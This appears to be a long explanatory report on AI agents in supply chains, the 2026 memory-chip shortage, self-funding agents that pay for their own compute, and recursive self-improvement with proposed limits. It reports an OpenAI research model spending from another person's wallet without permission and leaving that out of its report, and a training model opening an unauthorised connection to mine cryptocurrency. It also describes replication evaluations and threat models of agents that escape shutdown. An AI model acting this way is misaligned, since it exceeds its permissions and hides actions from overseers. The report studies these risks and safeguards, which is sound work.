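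More information sometimes made the results worse. A five-week sales history with an analysis of its ups and downs cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's sales alone. Information about stock and undelivered orders, which usually helps people, often made the models' swings larger. Rephrasing the goal also raised Qwen's cost from 728 to 1,236 in Long and colleagues' table, although they call the effect negligible for advanced models.

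### The same game, a different result

*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by four members of the team, reported that the newest models "overcame the bullwhip effect". The 2026 paper is more cautious because it looks beyond averages. In 30 identical 25-week games, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. Qwen's average was 1,585, and its worst game cost 2,847.

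The team calls this problem "agent bullwhip". A model faced with the same situation twice may order slightly different amounts, and those differences grow from the retailer to the factory and from week to week. The differences appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so better data about demand can't remove them.

Asking the model 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help either. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering rule and tend to overreact to unfilled orders or overlook goods already on the way. Repeated sampling mostly reproduces the same poor reasoning, much as averaging the judgments of many similar traders does not remove the error they share.

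Two remedies worked better. One was a budget limit of twice total customer demand, which cut Qwen's average cost in the longer game by 22% and its worst result by 45%. But a real firm doesn't know future demand, so such a limit could block a purchase it needs.

The other was reinforcement learning. The team ran groups of simulated games and adjusted the model towards decisions that led to lower costs than in the rest of the group. Qwen's average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and its worst result fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When the team instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

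Long and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the whole chain. But their best results came when all four agents learned as one shared model and each was scored on its own later costs, so pooling the four firms' experience may have mattered more than scoring them on their combined costs. Separate companies would find either hard to arrange, and using one model along the whole chain would expose every firm to any flaw in it.

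The typhoon paper's review cites research in which language models, like people, failed to count all the goods they had already ordered. It also cites a study in which agents that negotiated with each other produced smaller swings. *MANGO Arena* (2026), which has a language model run each company in a disrupted supply chain, reports that results varied enough between runs to reverse conclusions about which model was better. Rankings based on a few games, including the one above, are therefore not very reliable.

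### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

The memory-chip shortage shows how a real supply chain behaves under strain. AI created the demand behind it, but people at large companies appear to have placed the orders, and there is no public evidence that AI agents did.

The shortage centres on DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI server needs roughly eight to ten times as much DRAM as an ordinary one. It also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside AI processors. Making HBM uses production capacity that could otherwise go to ordinary memory. Sumit Sadana of the chipmaker Micron describes the trade-off as "three-to-one" in Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage*.

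DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold, though part of that may reflect a shift towards more expensive HBM. A Japanese distributor stopped taking new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones, according to *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* (Wang, 2026). Memory's share of the cost of a television's parts rose from 2.5-3% to 6-7% by January.

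Deloitte says that memory chip plants often take three to five years to build and bring up to full production, which would be a very large lead time (L) in the bullwhip formula.

### Did buyers order more than they needed?

Some memory chip buyers probably inflated their orders, but nobody has published a count. In January 2026, the three main makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, began asking buyers to disclose their end customers and order volumes, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). These checks show that the makers feared inflated orders.

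Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, said he had seen double booking increase in each severe shortage, according to Thairath. He compared it to travellers who book with a second airline when the first is full. Zhao has long experience in the industry, but his remark is a general observation, not a measurement of the 2026 orders.

Rand Technology, an electronics supplier, argues that this shortage is different because the big cloud companies are ordering for data centres already under construction. It also argues that if double ordering were common, the largest buyers would not still be so short of memory. The first argument is reasonable, but the second fails because buyers can exaggerate their orders under rationing and still go short. In the example with 1,000 chips, both customers ordered twice what they needed and received less than two-thirds of what they needed.

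The most informative evidence came in November 2026 from *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean news report on findings by the market researcher TrendForce. Chinese cloud companies had begun cutting their 2027 orders for drives made of NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. They had too much stock and too few AI processors. The cuts were larger than the extra orders from North American companies, and TrendForce expected NAND prices to start falling early in 2027.

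Some Chinese companies also cut orders for DRAM, but North American buyers quickly bought the chips they gave up. So at least some NAND buyers had ordered more than they could use, while most of the DRAM demand looks real. Even the NAND buyers may have over-ordered because of bad luck with processors rather than deliberately exaggerating their needs.

Any prediction that a glut will follow is an inference. Lee and colleagues noted in 1997 that the DRAM market was often said to be much more volatile than the computer market. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, the industry held 31 weeks' worth of memory in early 2023, after the previous boom. By January 2026, Samsung had about six weeks' worth of DRAM, roughly half its normal level.

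The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, doubts that supply will catch up before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). TrendForce's main forecast has DRAM prices levelling off in late 2027 and falling in 2028 (Yicai, 2026, *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温*, in Chinese). These forecasts roughly agree on timing but give little indication of how far prices would fall, which depends partly on how many of today's orders are real.

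### Safeguards that work across firms

Spending caps and approvals inside one company can't detect whether all its competitors are raising their orders too. Four measures apply to the whole supply chain instead.

If every firm sees what final customers buy, it can stop mistaking its neighbour's panic orders for changes in demand. Sharing this data reduced the variance ratio from 9.5 to 6.28 in the three-firm example and cut costs by 7-38% in the beer game. It does not remove the bullwhip, and firms may not want suppliers to know their sales. Sharing data among rival suppliers is riskier because it could help them fix prices. Memory prices had become an antitrust issue by July 2026 (Yu, 2026, *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain*).

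A firm can smooth its orders by averaging more past sales, or by closing only part of the gap between its stock and its target each week. If an AI agent places the orders, the firm can write either rule into the software around the agent, so that it holds even when the model overreacts. But smoothing slows the firm's response when demand really has changed. Chen and Samroengraja compared two ordering policies in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* (2004) and found that the one with smoother orders often cost the chain more overall.

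**Allocation by past sales.** A supplier short of goods can divide them according to what each customer bought last year. If the two customers in the rationing example had bought equal amounts, each would get 500 chips whatever it ordered, so neither would gain by exaggerating. This is probably the best remedy for inflated orders, and an AI agent could not get round it by ordering faster. But it penalises new and growing companies. The Japanese distributor's decision to serve only existing customers is an extreme version of this approach.

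**Deposits and cancellation limits** make it expensive to order goods and then back out, but they have to be large to work in a severe shortage. If the customer who needs 800 chips orders 1,600 while its rival orders honestly, it gains 167 chips by exaggerating if supply stays short. If supply recovers, it cancels the 800 it doesn't need and loses the deposit on them. If the two outcomes are equally likely and each extra chip would earn it $30, the expected gain is about $2,500, so the deposit must exceed about $6.25 a chip to deter it. That is nearly two-thirds of the price if a chip costs $10. The longer buyers expect the shortage to last, the larger the deposit has to be.

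Buyers seem to keep firm commitments. When the Chinese companies cut their DRAM orders for 2027, they left the volumes under long-term contracts alone. Some newer memory contracts commit buyers to a quantity but not a final price. The two sides settle at the market price when the contract ends, according to Tom's Hardware. Not knowing what the chips will cost should discourage buyers from exaggerating how many they need. But the makers have signed these contracts mainly with large North American technology companies, so smaller buyers may have to compete for the remaining supply.

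### Who could call a halt?

In a supply chain, limiting how fast orders can grow makes more sense than halting them all. A stock exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it, and a 15-minute pause does little harm. A supply chain consists of thousands of private contracts in many countries, and no organisation runs it or sees all the orders. Halting it would also stop deliveries that hospitals and factories need.

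The memory makers are best placed to impose a limit, since so much of the supply comes from three companies, and their checks on customers were a step in that direction. But they have mixed motives. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* points out that chip suppliers and their shareholders benefit from the shortage. The makers also can't safely agree on a common limit, because competition authorities might treat such an agreement as a cartel.

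Governments have more authority but see less of the chain. In June 2026 an industry coalition asked the Trump administration for urgent action, warning that AI data centres' demand for memory threatened other industries (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). A government could order suppliers on its territory to serve certain customers first, but two of the three big memory makers are South Korean, and such an order would change who goes short without reducing the shortage.

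If AI agents take over more of the ordering, the companies that provide the agents could also help control the swings. A company whose agents buy for thousands of businesses could see their combined orders rising, as Robinhood can see its customers' combined trades, and slow the orders down. It would have to do so without revealing one customer's plans to another.

Supply chains at least leave time to act, because orders build up over weeks or months. A public agency could not make anyone order less, but it could collect monthly figures on orders, stocks and final sales, and publish only the totals. If orders for a part doubled while sales of the products containing it stayed flat, every supplier would have reason to doubt the orders before building a new plant.

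## AI agents that earn money and pay for their own computing

A person or company can usually stop an AI agent by ceasing to pay for its computing. They would lose that control over an agent that paid its own bills. Such an agent could do paid work online, use the money to rent servers, run more copies of itself or a better model on those servers, and earn more.

### When a population of agents grows

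Suppose each copy earns m dollars a month and costs c dollars a month to run, and starting another copy costs k. Together, N copies have N(m − c) left over each month, which buys N(m − c)/k new ones. The population therefore grows only if m is greater than c, and its monthly growth rate is at most

(m − c)/k

Real growth would be slower, because new copies need time to find work and some money has to be kept for bad months.

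*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes two figures that allow a rough estimate of how fast such agents could multiply. The maker of one model reported that it cost about $1 an hour to run, or $730 a month. Someone else reported that an agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts, which would come to about $870 a month if it lasted. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have $140 a month left over. If a new copy cost $500 to set up, and every copy earned the same and spent its surplus on new copies, the population could grow by 28% a month, and one copy could become about 19 within a year.

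If pay fell by 20%, to $696, each copy would lose $34 a month and the whole population would eventually run out of money.

Competition could easily push pay down that far, because every new copy offers the same work as the others. If customers spend a total of $8,700 a month on this kind of writing, ten copies can earn $870 each. Twelve would earn $725 each, which is less than they cost to run, so growth stops at eleven. Even that much growth assumes the agents have no rivals. A person could rent the same model and undercut them, or the customers could rent it themselves.

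Qu and colleagues add the condition that new copies must start faster than copies can be shut down. In the growing example, a copy takes about three and a half months to pay for a replacement. If copies typically last less than that, the loop gain is below 1 and the population shrinks, even though every copy makes a profit while it runs.

### The review of "unstoppable" agents

The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group spanning several universities, published the review *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* in June 2026 and revised it in August (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). The review defines "unstoppable autonomous agents" as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down, and adds that they may have cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. Someone could release one deliberately, or an agent built to provide a service could escape its restricted environment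 and copy itself.

Whoever holds the secret key to a digital currency wallet controls the money in it. No bank has to approve the account, and no company can reverse a payment. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that create their keys inside secure hardware, so even the person who launched them can't get the keys out.

Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet does not make an agent independent, contrary to a popular claim. The agent can pay without asking anyone, but whoever runs its servers can still switch it off. To be unstoppable, it would also need computing that nobody can cut off, which is probably much harder to get than a wallet.

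The review mostly recommends guardrails and questions for research. It suggests building spending caps and transaction-rate limits into blockchain systems, along with circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly spends much faster or departs from its declared behaviour. These would help with an ordinary agent that malfunctions, but somebody who wanted to build an unstoppable agent would leave them out. The review does not settle how anyone could find and shut down such an agent when no single party has the authority to step in, or whom the law would treat as the operator if no human directs the agent's payments.

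Marino and Juels (2025), one of whom co-edited the review, had already argued in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that such access could cause new kinds of harm, and called for technical research on preventing them.

### Tests of whether models can get money and compute

Researchers have mostly tested the parts of the loop separately. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in 2025 with 20 evaluations. AISI's *RepliBench* covers four abilities:

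- obtaining a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- obtaining money or compute
- copying the model onto new machines
- keeping it running there, out of human control.

The tests ran in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. The best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would meet it. The models were good at handling cryptocurrency payments and using cloud companies' websites, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed a simple identity check, though AISI expected newer models to do better because image generation had improved.

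AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives later results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models tested by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. The leading models were best at obtaining money and compute, and weakest at copying themselves and keeping access to the new machines.

The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If four independent steps each work 60% of the time, all four work only 13% of the time. An agent that could retry freely would do far better, so its chances depend heavily on whether a failed attempt gets it caught. Copying also seems to have improved since then. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs* lists working-copy rates of 6% for Claude Opus 4 and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 in tests from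 May 2026.

There is less evidence on earning. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-copying, leaves out obtaining money and compute because they are too complex to simulate. Qu and colleagues point out that tests rarely measure both revenue and costs, so a model can pass a task that would lose it money. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which agents succeeded on only 2.5% of freelance projects, but that figure is probably far too low for current models. The 15 online businesses in Andon Labs' newest experiment are a better guide to m − c because they sell to real customers, and all of them were losing money.

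### Agents that have held or taken money

On 20 February 2026, programmer Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 of the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to make $1 million, according to ForkLog. Strangers then created a token with the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply. Two days later, somebody on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent instead sent all its tokens, worth about $250,000 on paper.

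Pash blamed a session reset that had wiped the agent's memory of its state, according to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*. Oramas (2026) reports in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* that the recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000 because the market was thin. A cap on single transfers, enforced outside the model, would have prevented the loss. The case is poor evidence that agents can earn a living, because the money came from the owner and from strangers' gifts.

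Sigil Wen, who develops software for agents that pay their own bills, said in February 2026 that thousands of these agents were already running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). The agents were using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed for revenue, which is evidence of high costs but not of income. The project's description of an agent includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." But Wen also mentions there that he is buying more servers for the project, so a person was still supplying the hosting.

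On Spore.fun, launched in 2024, agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study that found that, under market pressure, some of these agents survived and others died out. Qu and colleagues note that most such systems rely on one source of income, typically issuing "meme coins" (tokens based on jokes), so a change in a platform's rules could ruin them. The people who buy these coins are presumably speculators, not customers for the agents' work.

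In two other cases, agents took resources that nobody had offered them. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model had to get a trading app running on a test version of the Ethereum network, which charges small fees in test tokens. According to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the model failed to get free tokens and paid from somebody else's wallet. It had considered whether this was allowed and decided it was acceptable because the wallet's recovery phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then left the spending out of its report.

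People had supplied the task and the computing, but no money and no permission to spend any. The financial harm was negligible. The delay in detecting the spending is more worrying, because OpenAI found it only on 25 September, during an audit. It has since blocked internet access in similar tests and expanded its monitoring.

The other case happened while researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training a model called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the researchers' servers, which they first took for an ordinary security problem. They then matched the timing to the model's actions. The model had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted processors from its training to mining, which means doing calculations that a network rewards with cryptocurrency. The researchers had supplied the processors and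 tools, but no one had asked the model to mine cryptocurrency.

They call the mining a side effect of reinforcement learning. That explanation is incomplete, because mining did not help with the tasks and it is unclear why training would have rewarded it. If an agent can run on stolen computing, somebody else pays for the computing and any income is profit. Competition would then do little to limit the agent's growth, and the main defence would be for the machines' owners to notice the unauthorised use.

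### Could such a population grow?

Qu and colleagues think self-funding agents could appear in the near term. They accept that the difficulty of earning enough helps explain why no fully independent agent exists yet, but they argue that an agent has to be profitable only in some narrow line of work and that running costs are falling. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds the evolutionary argument that copies that earn more or hide better would replace the rest, making the population harder to stop. Wen expects agents eventually to outnumber people as computing gets cheaper.

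Falling costs help these agents less than they seem to, because rivals' costs fall too and competition then lowers pay. The evolutionary argument is stronger, but it holds only if copies differ from one another and pass on their differences. Exact copies would share the same weaknesses, and one recognisable pattern of behaviour could expose them all.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics. *The Agent Economy* (2026) observes that today's agents ultimately depend on a person who holds the legal identity, bank account or keys. Crypto projects often advertise autonomy to help sell a token, but a separate IC3 paper covering more than 1,900 projects found no clear evidence of autonomous trading on most platforms that advertise AI agents. Their tokens were still worth over $3 billion in total, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*.

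Qu and colleagues reply that control by cloud companies and governments would make such agents rarer but could not prevent them entirely, since agents can spread across providers and countries. They add that even a few agents could do a lot of damage, as early malware did. Their reply is reasonable, but a few agents that barely cover their costs are a much smaller problem than a growing population of them.

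Crime is the most likely way for an agent to earn well above its costs. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may drift into fraud if fraud pays better. Honest competitors would not reduce that income, but fraud would give banks and the police a reason to hunt for the agent. The disagreement depends heavily on how fast people can detect the agent. OpenAI took three months to discover what its model had done, almost as long as a copy in the growing example needs to pay for a replacement.

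### Where people could stop it

A self-funding agent has to receive money, hold it and spend it on computing. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money are an obvious place for identity checks, which typically compare an official document with a photograph of the customer. Allen and colleagues note that financial regulation applies mainly at this point. But some companies sell cloud computing and access to models directly for cryptocurrency, so an agent might never need an exchange.

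Identity checks at cloud companies would be harder to avoid, because an agent can't run without a computer. They would still fail if a person lent the agent an identity or the agent forged one. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how customers rent computing. A cloud company could repeat its identity check whenever a new customer's use grew quickly, which would interrupt an agent's cycle of earning money and renting more computing early on. The developer of a commercial model can also close an agent's account, although this doesn't work on models that anyone can download and run.

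Another option is to give each agent an identifier tied to a person or company responsible for it. Registries on the Ethereum blockchain already list agents' identities and reputations, but Allen and colleagues point out that recording a claim there doesn't make it accurate. Identifiers would help only if cloud and payment companies refused to serve agents without one. Even then, the responsible person might have disappeared or lost control of the agent. Qu and colleagues discuss giving such agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine them or make them carry insurance. They would also hold liable the people who launch or profit from an agent, because otherwise its legal status could shield those people.

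Authorities can also have funds frozen. Agents mostly pay with stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of the dollar. The two big issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze their own tokens and have done so to enforce sanctions. Nobody can freeze a currency such as ether in the same way. An agent could switch to ether, but its savings would then rise and fall in value while its bills stayed in dollars. Freezing an agent's funds also requires working out which wallets belong to it, and it can open new ones for free.

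Even a short freeze could badly damage a fast-growing population of agents. To grow at the maximum rate, the agents have to spend their whole surplus on new copies, which leaves them no reserve. Each copy in the example needs about $170 a week to keep running, so a freeze of a few weeks could shut most of them down. Agents that saved enough to survive a freeze would grow more slowly.

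## AI that builds its successors, and proposals to limit the pace

An agent that does research inside an AI company already has computing power, whereas a self-funding agent must first find customers to pay for it. The company can also use the agent's results directly in its next model. If that model is better at research, it can improve its own successor faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

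### The research loop and the revenue loop

In the research loop, AI systems write code, suggest experiments and run them. The useful results go into a new model, which then does the same work better. All this can happen on computers the company already owns or rents.

The revenue loop is slower because it depends on other people's businesses. A better model attracts customers and investors, and the company spends their money on chips, memory and electricity. The extra compute trains larger models and runs more copies of them. Share prices affect how cheaply an AI company can raise money. Anthropic recently had a very successful stock market launch, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A sell-off like the one on 5 November 2026 makes it harder for AI companies to raise money.

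How much compute the money buys depends on suppliers' prices. If memory makes up 20% of the price of a server, a rise in memory prices to 4.5 times their earlier level, like the one in this year's shortage, would make the server 70% more expensive, and the same budget would buy 41% fewer servers. AI companies' own demand caused much of that rise, so the revenue loop partly limits itself.

### When each improvement comes faster than the last

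The research loop worries people more because it might speed up without any new chips. Tom Davidson and others at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, analyse it with a standard model of how ideas accumulate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the equation, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

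growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, meaning roughly how much it can do with a given amount of compute. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The other two parameters matter most:

- λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the pace. At 0.6 it raises the pace by only 52%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way.
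- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At 0.4, each doubling of software quality lowers the pace by 24% unless effort rises.

If AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort. E then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, because the extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows down if r is below 1. The threshold is like a loop gain of 1 in a market, where each round of selling triggers an equally large one.

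With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first takes six months, the total time for all the doublings is

6 + 6 × 0.87 + 6 × 0.87² + … = 6/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months.

The table compares this with the opposite case, in which λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6.

| Doublings | Improvement in software | Time taken if r = 1.5 | Time taken if r = 0.67 |
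| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 23 months | 40 months |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 35 months | 10 years |
| 15 | 32,768-fold | 41 months | 24 years |

Software can't become infinitely good after 46 months, because some other limit would stop it first. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adds a limit to how good software can get. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much could happen before people had time to respond. In the example, the second five doublings take less than a year.

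The value of r gives the direction of change but not its speed. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but the limit would take about 90 months to reach.

### How well anyone knows r

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If every value in that range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r exceeds 1 would be about 58%.

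To estimate r from history, researchers compare how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. If software quality doubled every 16 months while effort doubled every 24, r would be about 1.5. But effort is hard to measure. If the researchers counted staff but overlooked a rapid increase in the compute used for experiments, effort might have doubled every 12 months, and r would be only 0.75. A plausible mistake in one input can therefore move the estimate across the threshold.

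*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a broader version of this complaint. It argues that earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which gave a substantial probability that r is above 1, rest on weak data and on models that don't fit the problem. It recommends targeted experiments instead, such as a company giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and AI help and seeing how far each one gets. That seems right, since fitting more curves to the same data is unlikely to settle much.

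### Time horizons in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the most widely cited measure of progress, the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

In METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

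This is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling METR had found for 2019 to 2025. It is less clear that progress sped up during 2026, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had already estimated a doubling time of 89 days (2.9 months) for models released since 2024.

However, multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than those that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models made much of that easier advance in 2024, so continuing to double their time horizon every 3.6 months on longer tasks may be more impressive.

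The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. In its January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take people through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time too, but this is untested.

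The best reason for doubt is that real research is messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant gap of that size would put real work only a year and a half behind the benchmarks, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. If that continues, the benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI could take over research.

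The gap is probably partly due to some skills being easier to train than others. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in those two fields, and warned that other skills may not have sped up as much. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Choosing which question to study is a large part of research, and nobody has an automatic test for it.

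### How much research AI already does

AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but that share is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their work. If coding takes up 30% of a project and AI makes it instant, the project finishes only 1.4 times as fast. If AI instead does 80% of all the work ten times as fast, and people do the rest at their old pace, the project finishes 3.6 times as fast. As AI speeds up its share of the work, the parts it can't yet do soon take up most of the project's time.

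Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the whole research process AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic published a first set of its own figures and says it will let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company to check them.

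METR tried to measure AI's effect on the pace of research from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look an outsider has had at the research loop. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

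Outsiders can't fully check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster with one of two randomly assigned AI models. Those using the newer Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is decent evidence that better models make better research assistants, but it comes from one task whose results are very easy to score.

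OpenAI's data are harder to interpret. In November the company published scores showing how well each of its models predicted text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The scores barely changed for years and then improved quickly in 2026, which could mean that AI had begun to accelerate the research. But gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. This explanation fits the timing well, so the jump is weak evidence of self-improvement.

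Even a real doubling in research speed would not show that r is above 1, because research could then stay at that pace. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the METR assessment strongly supports the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately supports the view that progress will then keep accelerating, which Davidson thinks "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, full automation would probably make progress two to three times as fast, and Davidson doubts that people could cope with that either.

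### What could slow the loops

A moderate shortage of compute for experiments could stop AI progress from accelerating, even if the basic returns to research (r) are good. Suppose that compute stays fixed, so researchers spend more time waiting for it and a 1% increase in research labour raises total effort by only s%. Progress then accelerates only if r × s is above 1. At an r of 1.5, s must be above 0.67, and at Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2, it must be above 0.83.

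Davidson replies that progress has roughly doubled in speed although compute has grown no faster than before. That rules out the strongest version of the argument, in which extra labour makes hardly any difference, but a bottleneck could still appear later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some new methods may also work only in larger models than anyone has yet trained, and companies can't discover those methods without more compute.

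A shortage of chips or memory slows the revenue loop directly. It slows the research loop less, because a company can move computers from its customers to its researchers. Raising research's share of compute from 20% to 60% would triple research compute without new chips, but the company would lose revenue and could make a change that large only once. Anthropic's proposed figures on how companies divide their compute would reveal such a move.

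**Factories.** In the worked example, the research loop reaches its limit in under four years. A memory plant begun at the same time could take up to five years to reach full production, which might be too late to affect the loop. But if r is below 1, long-run progress depends on growth in compute, so the pace of construction matters a great deal.

Physical tests slow many uses of AI, such as developing new drugs, robots and chips. Most research on AI software needs no laboratory, but it does need training runs. According to gw, outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. In the example, each doubling after the first five takes only three months, so if every doubling needed a new run of that length, training time would start to limit the loop after about two years. However, much recent progress did not require better pretraining. OpenAI's models improved greatly between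 2023 and late 2025 while their pretraining scores stayed almost flat.

None of these constraints looks certain to stop the research loop, and nobody designed them to. A company facing a shortage will also spend heavily to get around it. These weaknesses are the main argument for deliberate limits.

### Who would measure, and what would make anyone stop

Four proposals were under discussion in the United States by early December 2026:

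- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It has not become law.
- In November, Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement in the next Congress.
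- Six companies have agreed to dates for carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

| Proposal | What it measures | Who checks | What triggers a stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed limits | How well models predict text, and whether people can monitor them | Nobody named | Reaching a limit without adequate safeguards |
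| Ban on superintelligence | A list of "precursor" traits | Presumably a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Having a listed trait; the bill also pauses advanced development |
| Ban on self-improvement | Whether AI is building better AI | Would depend on the bill | The self-improvement itself |
| White House accord | Companies' internal safety controls | Auditors hired by the companies | No capability level among the agreed dates |

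### Limits based on predicting text

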